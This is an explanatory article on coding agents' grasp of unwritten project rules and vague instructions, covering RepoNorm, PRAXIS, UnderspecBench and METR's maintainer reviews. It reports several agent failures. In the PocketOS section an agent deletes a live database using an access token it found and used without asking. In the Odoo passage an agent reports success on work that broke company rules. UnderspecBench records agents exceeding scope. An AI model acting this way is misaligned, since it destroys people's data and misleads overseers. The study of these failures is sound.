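Meta's agents found a program's rules by reading its files, and other agents reviewed what they wrote. Two research systems from 2026 add checks that rely less on another agent's opinion. RepoNorm searches a project for code that contradicts a suspected rule. PRAXIS has an agent rewrite parts of a program and compares the results with the originals. Both systems produce notes for coding agents to use in later tasks, and both improved the agents' work. It is less clear how much of what they found was unwritten and how much was intended.

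### Rule, scope, condition and exception

RepoNorm's makers, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, represent a norm as four parts:

n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the rule, s is the scope (the files it covers), c is the condition under which it applies, and e is any exception. In the instruction "For new tests, use pytest" (a tool for running tests), the rule is to use pytest, the scope is the folder of tests, the condition is that someone is adding a new test, and there is no exception. An agent that missed the condition might also convert every old test to pytest.

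A norm can apply more widely than the code that shows evidence of it. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, has an encoder that cannot accept certain malformed characters. A single existing function repairs these characters when the encoder rejects them, and a comment explains why. The norm applies to any new code that sends text to the encoder, but an agent adding a way to encode long texts in chunks called the encoder without the repair. Its code still passed all 18 functional checks.

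RepoNorm collects norms before the agent gets a task. It takes written rules from sources such as contribution guides and configuration files. It looks for unwritten ones by searching the code for patterns and then for exceptions to them.

### How two counterexamples narrowed a rule

He and colleagues show how this works with Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates, for example to produce web pages. Jinja's filters are small functions that transform a value. The filters `first` and `random` pick an item from a list, and if the list is empty, both return a special "undefined" value that stands for a missing result. This suggested the hypothesis that every filter that turns a list into a single value returns "undefined" when the list is empty.

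RepoNorm then listed the functions in Jinja's filter file and checked the relevant ones. The filters `last`, `min` and `max` also fitted the hypothesis, but `sum` and `join` did not. `sum` returns its starting value, normally 0, and `join`, which combines items into one string, returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrowed the rule to filters that select an item from the list, so `sum` and `join` no longer count against it.

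The system allows only one such revision at this stage, then checks the narrower rule again. With unlimited revisions, it could turn almost any pattern into a rule with no exceptions by excluding whatever didn't fit.

RepoNorm also tries not to count the same evidence twice. `min` and `max` share code, so their agreement is not independent support. Similarly, five database clean-ups that reuse one list of files count as one observation. The edit history supplied some further evidence, because programmers kept the "undefined" result when they reorganised the asynchronous version of `first`, which can wait for data while other work continues.

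The behaviour was partly documented. Jinja's *Template Designer Documentation* explains what `sum` returns for an empty list. For `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`, the only hint is that "Undefined" appears in a technical description of the possible results. An old copy of Jinja's code in Android's repository attaches the message "No first item, sequence was empty" to the result of `first`, so a programmer had clearly planned for that case. But this doesn't show that anyone had a general rule in mind.

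Another rule fits the same seven filters: return "undefined" if an empty list has no sensible result. For example, an empty list has a sum, 0, but no first item. The two rules differ on a new filter that computes averages. RepoNorm's rule doesn't cover it, because an average is not an item selected from the list. Under the other rule, the filter should return "undefined" for an empty list, because the average of no numbers has no sensible value. Counterexamples ruled out the original hypothesis, but they can't rule out either of these rules, because both fit every filter RepoNorm checked.

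Knowing the reason for the behaviour would settle the matter, but He and colleagues' four parts do not include one. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to extract reasons from programmers' discussions of proposed changes. In one example, a programmer working on Django, a framework for building websites, removed duplicate database results with a command called `distinct()`. The change passed the tests and entered the project, but developers later reversed it because it did not work properly with the PostgreSQL database. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one.

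When Yu and colleagues gave the original problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` and passed all the tests. The finished code shows which solution the reviewers chose, but their reasons for rejecting the others are in the discussion. Giving agents the relevant constraints reduced the share they violated by up to 6.35 percentage points, but they still violated more than 30%.

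### What the norms changed

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, using three lightweight models. They compiled 160 reference norms separately and measured how many of the applicable norms each agent followed. The table shows the results with and without RepoNorm's notes.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
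| All norms followed | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Norms on tests, documentation and style | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Norms on how the program behaves | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Norms that the task description omitted | 52.1% → 61.3% | 50.1% → 55.8% | 43.4% → 49.7% |
| Tasks that passed every functional test | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |

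With RepoNorm, agents followed 7.4% to 10.8% more norms overall and 11.3% to 17.7% more of those the task description omitted, in relative terms. The increase in working code was not statistically significant. Few changes both worked and followed every norm. The best model produced such changes on ten of the 121 tasks with RepoNorm and four without it.

A norm missing from the task description may still be written down elsewhere, in which case nobody has to infer it. For example, Jinja's contribution guide requires programmers to add each code change to a changelog, a list of what is new in each version. In one run without RepoNorm, an agent added an option to a filter, wrote tests and updated the documentation. It passed all 171 functional checks but did not add the change to the changelog.

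He and colleagues don't separate the gains due to written rules from those due to inferred ones. The largest gains were in tests, documentation and similar work, which contribution guides often cover. Norms about the program's behaviour are closer to the "undefined" example, but the changes there were small and uncertain, partly because two of the models already followed about 95% of these norms. The study is therefore better evidence that collecting scattered rules helps agents than that RepoNorm recovers unwritten intentions.

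The kind of notes seems to matter. He and colleagues also gave the agents general documentation that a system called CodeWiki had generated from the same repositories. This documentation hardly affected how many norms the agents followed, even though two of the three models solved more tasks with it. An agent that reads how Jinja's filters work may find it easier to write a new one and still not realize that the changelog needs an entry.

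### What one wrong norm in seven could cost

In a sample of 300 norms that RepoNorm had accepted, 258 (86%) were correct. An average project's package contains about 142 norms, so at that rate around 20 would be incorrect. If an agent consulted five norms for a task and errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%.

A norm counted as wrong if any part of it was inaccurate. This standard was strict, and some of the norms that failed it would still be useful. For example, a changelog norm that names the wrong condition might lead an agent to add an unnecessary entry, which a maintainer can delete in seconds.

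A norm with too wide a scope can do more damage. Suppose RepoNorm had kept its original hypothesis about Jinja, and someone asked an agent to make the filters consistent. The agent might "correct" `sum` to return "undefined" for an empty list. The online shop's total for an empty basket could then change from £0 to a blank. A reviewer who trusted the norm might approve the change, especially if the agent had updated the tests to match.

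Agents can't be relied on to question an outdated norm. In Xu and Wu's experiments, Claude Code and Codex usually followed instruction files that were out of date. Even correct norms add to an agent's work, as Gloaguen and colleagues found with context files. With RepoNorm, the agents used about a third more tokens and a quarter more time.

RepoNorm could make fewer mistakes by accepting fewer norms, but it already misses most of the reference norms. Its accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160. When an automated reviewer admitted more candidates, full coverage rose to 84, but precision fell to 75%. At that precision, roughly 111 of the about 448 norms in an average package would contain a mistake.

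A team could set different standards for different kinds of norm, accepting doubtful ones about changelogs but not about how refunds work. RepoNorm stores the evidence with each norm and has a web page where developers can accept or reject norms. He and colleagues did not test how well developers make these decisions.

### Code that ran but failed every test

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed PRAXIS for specialised projects whose rules a model is unlikely to have learned in training. They first had an agent called OpenHands, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, write 131 functions from the benchmark KoCo-Bench (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It wrote 25 of them (19.1%) correctly.

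The researchers then supplied the source code of everything that the correct version of each function used. This gave a relative gain of 19.9% (about five more functions). They also had the agent explore the repository and summarise what it learned about this code. Adding the summaries gave a relative gain of only 4.8% (one or two functions).

One of the failures involved a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The system converts each question and each passage into a list of numbers, then looks for passages with numbers similar to the question's. The project's existing code puts each question into a fixed template before converting it. The passages need the same template so that their numbers are comparable, but the agent converted them without it. Its code ran without errors but failed every test because it broke this unwritten rule and one other.

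Jiang and colleagues write that such knowledge exists only in developers' minds. That seems too strong here, since the code that handles questions shows half of the rule. An agent could have worked out the rest by comparing how the project treats questions and passages, much as it could have compared the two configuration modes at Meta.

Other agents found more by reading. KoCo-Bench includes eight functions from systems of this kind. OpenHands solved one of them, while SWE-Agent, which searches repositories differently, solved four with the same model. In the benchmark's own tests, Claude Code solved five with a stronger model. An agent that explored the project differently could therefore find at least some of what OpenHands missed.

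### Learning by rewriting existing functions

PRAXIS has an agent practise on the project before it starts real work:

1. It chooses functions that contain business rules, that many other functions use, or that themselves use many others.
2. A model writes a description of each function and a set of test inputs. PRAXIS keeps the function only if these inputs run more than 80% of its lines.
3. PRAXIS removes the function's code, and the agent writes a new version from the description.
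4. It runs both versions on the same inputs, a method called differential testing, and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent gets up to three rounds of revision. If differences remain, it sees the original code.
5. The agent records what it learned as a note. The note states when the knowledge applies, what it is, what evidence supports it and how confident the system is, from 0 to 1.
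6. PRAXIS attaches the note to the function on a dependency graph, a map of which functions use one another's code or data. It also copies the note to connected functions if a model judges it relevant to them.
7. During later tasks, notes with a confidence of at least 0.7 appear automatically when an agent searches for, reads or edits the function.

Suppose the payment program has a function that splits a refund equally between two cards. For a refund of 1,001 pence, the original pays 501 pence to the first card and 500 to the second, while the agent's version pays 500 to the first and 501 to the second. The comparison reveals the difference, and the agent writes a note that the odd penny goes to the first card. Months later, another agent working on a refund report opens the function and sees the note without having to search for it.

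If several notes express the same knowledge, PRAXIS merges them and raises the confidence:

merged confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

Two notes, each with a confidence of 0.6, would be too uncertain to show separately, but the merged note has a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 and passes the threshold. Combining them this way is reasonable only if the notes are independent, and the same model wrote them all and may misread similar code in the same way twice. RepoNorm tries to account for evidence with a shared origin, but this formula treats the notes as independent.

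### How much practice added

The table converts Jiang and colleagues' percentages into numbers of functions.

| Method | Functions solved out of 131 |
|---|---|
| OpenHands alone | 25 |
| OpenCollab, the best rival | 36 |
| PRAXIS | 42 |
| PRAXIS with notes from reading code instead of practice | 36 |
| PRAXIS with plain text instead of structured notes | 38 |
| PRAXIS without sharing and merging notes on the graph | 37 |
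| PRAXIS with a text-similarity search instead of notes that appear with the code | 37 |

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that reading source code can recover much of a project's tacit knowledge, although they conclude that it "cannot be recovered through direct source code analysis". Notes from reading alone raised the number of solved functions from 25 to 36, which is 11 of the 17 that the full system added. Practice accounts for the other six, which is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

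The benefit also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 16.0% to 42.7%, but with Qwen3.6-Plus it rose only from 25.9% to 27.5%. In a separate test on scientific software, PRAXIS raised the share of bugs the agent fixed from 27.2% to 31.2%.

Two volunteer engineers sorted 75 of the notes by type:

- 26 were business rules, such as how a project calculates rewards.
- 18 described how to use a particular programming interface.
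- 17 were undocumented assumptions about a function's inputs and results.
- 11 concerned the handling of errors.
- Three were mostly matters of style.

The engineers rated the notes 4.28 out of 5 on average for truthfulness. Most knowledge that fits in a note like this is what Collins calls relational.

Practice can also help for reasons that have little to do with a project's conventions. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model invent bugs for a project, propose fixes, judge its own attempts and improve a guidance file accordingly. The model never ran the code during this practice. An agent solved 33.0% of real bug reports with the finished guidance and 25.5% without any.

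The gain came from producing more patches in a form the benchmark could test. About 59% of the testable patches were correct, with or without the guidance. Nearly half of the lines added to the guidance through practice were about procedure, such as writing down the name of a failing test before fixing the bug. Guidance tuned for one model also disrupted another model's work, which suggests it partly compensated for the first model's habits.

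PRAXIS's notes are more specific to each project. Jiang and colleagues inspected 50 runs and found that the agent had used the notes in 41 and that the notes had contributed meaningfully in 36.

### Correction without a teacher

PRAXIS resembles an apprenticeship in that the agent does realistic work and learns from its mistakes. It gets more feedback than the trainee butchers who could not watch experienced ones cutting meat. But it has existing code instead of a teacher, and running that code doesn't show which of its features anyone intended.

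The odd penny may go to the first card because a bank requires it, or because a programmer happened to write the function that way. A colleague might know the reason, but the difference between the two versions is the same either way. The original could also contain a bug. If it lost a penny whenever a refund was split between three cards, an agent that refunded the full amount would appear to be wrong. PRAXIS might then record the loss as a business rule and pass it on to later agents.

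KoCo-Bench would not expose this mistake. Where a project had no tests for a function, Jiang and colleagues ran the existing code and used its output as the expected answer. The practice tasks and the benchmark therefore used the same kind of expected answers, and an agent that reproduced an accident in the code would score as well as one that understood the code's purpose. A harder test would ask the agent to change a function to meet a new requirement, then have maintainers judge whether it had kept the right features.

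Comparing outputs also misses structural problems. The newcomer who stored gift vouchers separately from the list of what customers owed still got the right totals, so differential testing would have found nothing wrong. Naur's Group A objected to such proposals because they knew how the compiler was supposed to grow.

The recorded differences could still help a team get answers from people, though PRAXIS doesn't include this step. A maintainer and a newcomer may never think to discuss the odd penny, but a difference between the agent's version and the original gives them a specific question: "The first card gets the extra penny. Is that deliberate?" Answering takes much less effort than writing documentation from memory, and even "nobody knows" is a useful answer.

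### Gaps that agents do not notice

The agent that left out the template submitted its work with full confidence. Jiang and colleagues found no sign in its actions or written reasoning that it had noticed a gap. It never looked for the missing rule, and nothing it saw suggested that there was one.

Agents can be quite good at noticing that something is missing when there is a visible sign of it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions mentioned eight attached documents when it had only four. It asked another agent for the rest. A different agent, preparing legal documents for a loan, saw that its records referred to a commitment letter it did not have. It planned to point this out prominently, but it drafted the documents without contacting any of the three agents it could have asked, one of which had the letter.

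This failure to act on evidence is common. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in software repair tasks so that agents could not finish without outside help. In 19,371 runs with eight models, nearly every agent that needed help had gathered enough evidence to know it, but 34.0% of these runs continued until the budget ran out. A tool for requesting help reduced that share to 6.7%.

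Such a tool would probably have done little for the agent that left out the template, because nothing indicated to the agent that it needed help. PRAXIS avoids this problem by displaying its notes whether or not the agent asks for them.

The evidence that agents don't notice these gaps is limited. Jiang and colleagues describe one case in detail and say it reflects a wider set of failures, but they don't report how many. An agent may also have doubts it doesn't write down. A more direct test would let agents question someone who knows the hidden rules and count how often they ask about a rule before getting any hint that it exists.

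A team can also require agents to run checks even when they suspect nothing. Before finishing a function, an agent could look at three other places where the project handles the same kind of data. This might have revealed the template, and it would have shown the payment team's newcomer that amounts are in pence. The check takes time on every task, including those with nothing to find. It also cannot reveal a decision that has left no trace in the code, so someone would have to tell the agent about, for example, a manager's plan to stop selling gift vouchers next month.

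## What agents do when the instruction leaves the target open

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software for trying out changes. When it ran into a problem with login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

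### What PocketOS had and had not told the agent

Crane and Railway, the cloud company that stored the database, agree that nobody had asked for a deletion. Crane does not quote the task, so it is unclear how explicitly the task confined the agent to the staging environment.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted two of its written rules, one against guessing and one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a storage volume is not a command in git, a program that records changes to a repository, so the second rule did not strictly cover it, although its purpose plainly did.

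The agent made the deletion with an access token, a digital key that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. He too was missing a fact, that the token could also delete storage, so he could not have warned the agent. He complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the company had not made it obvious which kind to choose.

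The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can say what is likely to please the user. The explanation is a plausible reconstruction and can't be relied on as a record of what went on inside the model.

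Crane confirmed the following Monday that Railway had recovered the data, as Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*.

### One task in 32 wordings

A single incident does not show how often agents make such mistakes, or which gap in an instruction causes them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites PocketOS as a case where an instruction failed to enforce its scope, and introduces a test, UnderspecBench, to study the problem. Its 69 families of tasks cover DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, and include deleting old files, restarting a service and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

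They varied three things in the instruction:

- The clarity of the action has four levels. The clearest states exactly what to do, and the vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is live.
- The certainty of the target also has four levels. The clearest gives an object's full name, while the vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
- The reach of possible damage has two levels, a contained system or one that other people share.

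This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. One task is to delete a temporary branch, a separate line of changes in a repository. The table uses invented wording to show how each change works.

| What varies | Clear or contained | Vague or far-reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Delete the branch temp/voucher-test" | "Sort out the branch temp/voucher-test" |
| Target | "Delete the branch temp/voucher-test" | "Delete the old branch" |
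| Possible damage | "Delete temp/voucher-test from the development repository" | "Delete temp/voucher-test from the shared production repository" |

The files, tools and correct result stay the same in all 32 versions. A program compares the system before and after each run, then checks the differences against a list of what should and should not have changed. Deleting a colleague's branch counts as hitting the wrong target, and deleting every temporary branch when one was enough counts as exceeding the scope. A run is a safe success only if the agent makes the intended change and no others.

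Ji and colleagues switched off the step in which a person approves each command. Many teams keep that step, so the results do not predict how often accidents happen in practice. The results may still be relevant to those teams, because users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to an Anthropic report that Ji and colleagues cite. That figure does not show how many approved actions were mistakes.

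### How often agents guessed

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the range as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages cover only the runs in which the agent acted, and exclude the many in which it asked a question or stopped. The table gives both shares, with the share of acted runs calculated from the paper's results.

| Agent and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary (all runs) | Crossed a boundary (acted runs) | Asked a question (all runs) |
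|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

Four of the five configurations crossed a boundary about equally often when they acted. They differed much more in how often they acted. DeepSeek-v4 acted most, so it had both the most safe successes (36.8% of runs) and the most violations. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks.

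Vague targets did the most harm. Among runs in which agents acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% with the clearest targets to 8.6% with the vaguest, while the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague actions had a smaller effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent told to "sort out" one named branch can do only limited damage to other branches.

The effect of vague targets comes partly from the test's design, because the scoring program accepts only one target even when the instruction fits several. An agent that picks the right one may simply be lucky. A more informative result is that the agents usually acted even when the target was vague. They acted in 70.9% of runs with the clearest targets and 59.5% with the vaguest. Multiplied by the error rates, these shares mean that agents acted on the wrong target in about 7% of all runs with the clearest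 targets and about 45% with the vaguest.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator would know things about the organization that help identify the target. A team member who hears "delete the old branch" may remember which one the team discussed that morning. The benchmark leaves out most of this context, so it mainly shows whether agents stop when they lack information. It is weaker evidence of how well they would use a real team's chats and edit history.

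### Warnings that hardly changed behaviour

Agents acted about as often when the instruction described a contained system (65.5% of runs) as when it described a shared one (64.0%). The share of those actions that were safe was also nearly the same, at 42.4% and 43.0%. The possible damage should matter much more than this, because agents have more reason to ask when a mistake could do more damage, as with the database index.

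This does not prove that agents ignore danger, because the warning was only in the wording and the system itself was the same either way. The vaguer descriptions of the action also hinted that the system was live, and agents acted less often on those, with the share falling from 72.3% to 58.5%. Danger may explain some of that fall, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of vagueness. Two of the three models were small versions, and stronger ones may be more careful, although the model behind the deletion at PocketOS was Anthropic's flagship at the time.

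The kind of system affected the results more than the warning did. Agents exceeded their scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the area, when a task involved a single object, such as a file or an issue in a tracker. They did so in 59.8% of runs when it involved the shared machinery that directs traffic or releases new versions, and in 77.2% when it involved infrastructure and monitoring. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to stop sending customers to one faulty server. The setting that does this may control every server, so a slightly careless edit can take the whole shop offline. The manager who gave the instruction may not know that the servers share a setting, and so would have no reason to mention it.

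### When agents ask and when an answer helps

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but vaguer actions did not raise the rate steadily. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest action, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. A very vague request gives the agent nothing as specific to ask about.

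How often a model asks also depends on the software it runs in. Codex 5.1 mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, and recommend choosing a program with a dedicated tool for questions. Their figures give this advice only limited support, because the model crossed boundaries about as often in Codex (32.6% of runs) as in OpenCode (32.2%), and had fewer safe successes in Codex (15.5% against 25.3%).

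The comparison somewhat understates the value of asking, because the run ended when an agent asked a question, without an answer. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), agents repairing software could question a simulated user who had the full specification. Few of these older models could tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, so being able to ask helped little when an agent did not realise it needed to.

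*Ask or Assume?* (2026) separates spotting missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this split system solved 69.40% of underspecified repair tasks, compared with 61.20% for a single agent. The split system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

That is about eight more solved tasks in every hundred. Suppose the system asks one question on 60 of the hundred tasks, and each answer takes someone five minutes. The answers then take five hours, or about 37 minutes for each additional task solved. That is worthwhile if finding and redoing a wrong repair takes half a day, but not if the agent's mistakes are obvious and quick to fix. Each interruption may also take up more of someone's time than the five minutes spent answering. A simulated user with the full specification always knows the answer, whereas nobody at PocketOS could have told the agent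 what the token could delete.

An agent could instead test whether an instruction is vague by doing the task several times and asking the user only if the results differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, warn against relying on this, because a model may settle on the same reading every time even though the instruction allows others. An agent told to "clear out the old customer records" might delete them in all five attempts when the manager wanted them archived, so it would never ask.

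Writing every requirement into the instruction would avoid some questions, but it would not fully solve the problem. Yang, Shi and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don’t Say* that language models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. Prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. But stating all the requirements did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models follow only so many instructions well. A team may do better to state the target and the limits on destructive actions than to try to list everything it wants.

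### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for these situations. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. When a model is unsure whether the user would want a side effect, it should lean towards caution, especially if the effect would be irreversible.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude to avoid reading requests too literally or too freely, and to respect standards that users would not think to mention, such as staying with the programming language they already use. It also says that stopping to check with a person is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

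These rules require much the same judgment that UnderspecBench measures, including more care when mistakes would be serious. The benchmark does not test them directly, since Haiku 4.5 is older than the 2026 constitution. The rules also leave the model to judge which steps are serious, which is the hardest part. An agent that believes a volume belongs only to the staging environment may not regard deleting it as serious, in which case the rules would not make it stop.

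### Not knowing a limit and not keeping to it

An agent can cross a limit because it does not know the limit exists, or because it knows about the limit but does not follow it. More documentation helps only with the first problem.

Some agents stay within limits once somebody states them. A blog post also called *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports an experiment by Qu and colleagues with Claude Code. The rate of out-of-scope actions was 0.0% when the instructions contained a statement about consent and 17.1% when the statement was removed.

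*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes failures that another sentence of instruction would probably not have prevented. The researchers gave an agent the rules of an invented company and had it do office work in Odoo, a program that businesses use for orders, stock and staff records. Under one rule, an employee's days off should be consecutive, but the agent scheduled separate days and reported success. In purchasing tasks, it looked up the required profit margins correctly but left them out of its plan.

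Another rule allowed orders only from American suppliers. The agent would have stated this rule correctly if asked, but the code it wrote to apply the rule searched company names for words such as "American" and "Northern" instead of checking the field that held each supplier's country.

Ivanov and colleagues tested only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 20 scenarios, and the failures came mainly in the complicated ones. The researchers suggest that part of the cause is feedback, because the agent gets plenty on whether its code runs but almost none on whether it is following the company's rules. For example, Odoo returns an error message when the agent misspells a field name, but it accepts an order from a forbidden supplier without an error.

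An agent can also go around an obstacle. At PocketOS, Cursor needed an access token to delete the volume, and Crane writes that Cursor searched for one and used it without asking. Describing a restriction more fully may do little to stop an agent that looks for ways around obstacles.

Cursor probably both lacked a fact and broke a rule. It did not know that the volume held live data, but it had a rule against guessing and could have checked. It could quote the rule afterwards, which shows that the text was available to it but not that the rule affected its decision. A team can learn more by having the agent state, before it acts, which limits apply and how its plan stays within them. If the agent leaves out a limit, better instructions may help. If it describes the limit correctly but its plan still crosses it, the team needs a check that does not depend on the agent.

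Odoo could, for example, reject any order whose supplier has the wrong country in its record. Someone must know about a limit before they can build a check like that, and Crane did not know what the token could do. Railway's remedy does not require such knowledge. Its website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but deletion requests sent directly by other programs took effect at once. Railway now delays both for 48 hours. The delay would have protected PocketOS whether the agent had misunderstood the rules or disregarded them, if someone had noticed the missing database in that time.

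## Maintainers judging code that passes the tests

Railway's delay gives people time to stop a harmful action, but only if they recognise it as harmful. For most code, the person who has to recognise the harm is the maintainer who reviews the pull request. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported how often maintainers would accept agents' changes that had passed the tests. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

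### What METR's maintainers rejected

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check each solution automatically. It recruited four active maintainers of these projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results apply to agents well behind today's.

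METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from agents. It mixed in 47 fixes that people had written and that the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, perhaps because reviewers disagree or because standards had changed since. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share accepted / 0.68

METR's averages imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23% also satisfied a maintainer. The adjustment raises the second figure to about 33%, which leaves a gap of 24.2 points between the unrounded figures. The jobs were small, and the human fixes for them changed about 17 lines on average.

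The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer judged the pytest changes, so the larger gap there may be due as much to that person as to the project.

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason. METR's categories only partly separate unwritten standards from plain faults:

| Reason for rejection | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|
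| The change does not solve the problem or has bugs | Usually a plain fault |
| The change breaks other code | A plain fault, though the agent may not have known what depended on that code |
| The code is verbose, badly styled or ignores the project's standards | A mixture of unwritten standards, written rules and ordinary bad style |
| Other | Unclear |

Some of the code did not work and the tests missed it, so part of the gap has nothing to do with unwritten intentions. The mix of failures also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

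METR made the review easier for agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. But each agent had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

### Newer models and real projects

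In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build maintainers' standards into an automatic test. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed what would make them accept or reject a solution. A solution that fails any essential criterion, called a blocker, scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which weighted criteria it meets.

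Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. The maintainers could evidently put much of what they knew into words, at least for one task at a time, but no team would spend that long on an ordinary change.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is harder than the previous version and covers newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and no other model that Cognition lists reached 30%. These scores are not acceptance rates, so they can't be compared with METR's. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks. The new version puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer from the instruction and the code. For example, an agent told about a bug in one function should also fix the same bug in a similar function nearby.

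Newer models still fall short in some kinds of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Acceptance rates in real projects look much better, but they are hard to interpret. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. Projects accepted 87.4% of those from agents whose involvement was undisclosed and 78.9% of those from people. But among similar changes within the same project, the agents' rate was 4.0 points lower than people's. Agents were apparently more active in projects that accept nearly everything. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which draws on 717 manually inspected pull requests, adds that rejections often reflect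 a project's workflow or a reason nobody recorded, as well as failures by the agent.

### Why tests and reviewers miss the same things

One of Lu and colleagues' tasks shows how code can pass every test and still break a standard. The agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a program and use it for all warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

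The maintainer had made this a reason for rejection. A test that compares the program's output can't detect it, because the output will differ only after a change that nobody has made yet. Somebody could write a check for this pattern, but they would have to think of the problem first.

Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, auditors examined SWE-Bench Pro, another popular coding benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions omitted and that nobody could reasonably infer. The auditors tried to separate these from gaps that an agent could have filled by reading nearby code. A failed test is therefore evidence that an agent missed a convention only if the agent could have inferred that convention from the material it had.

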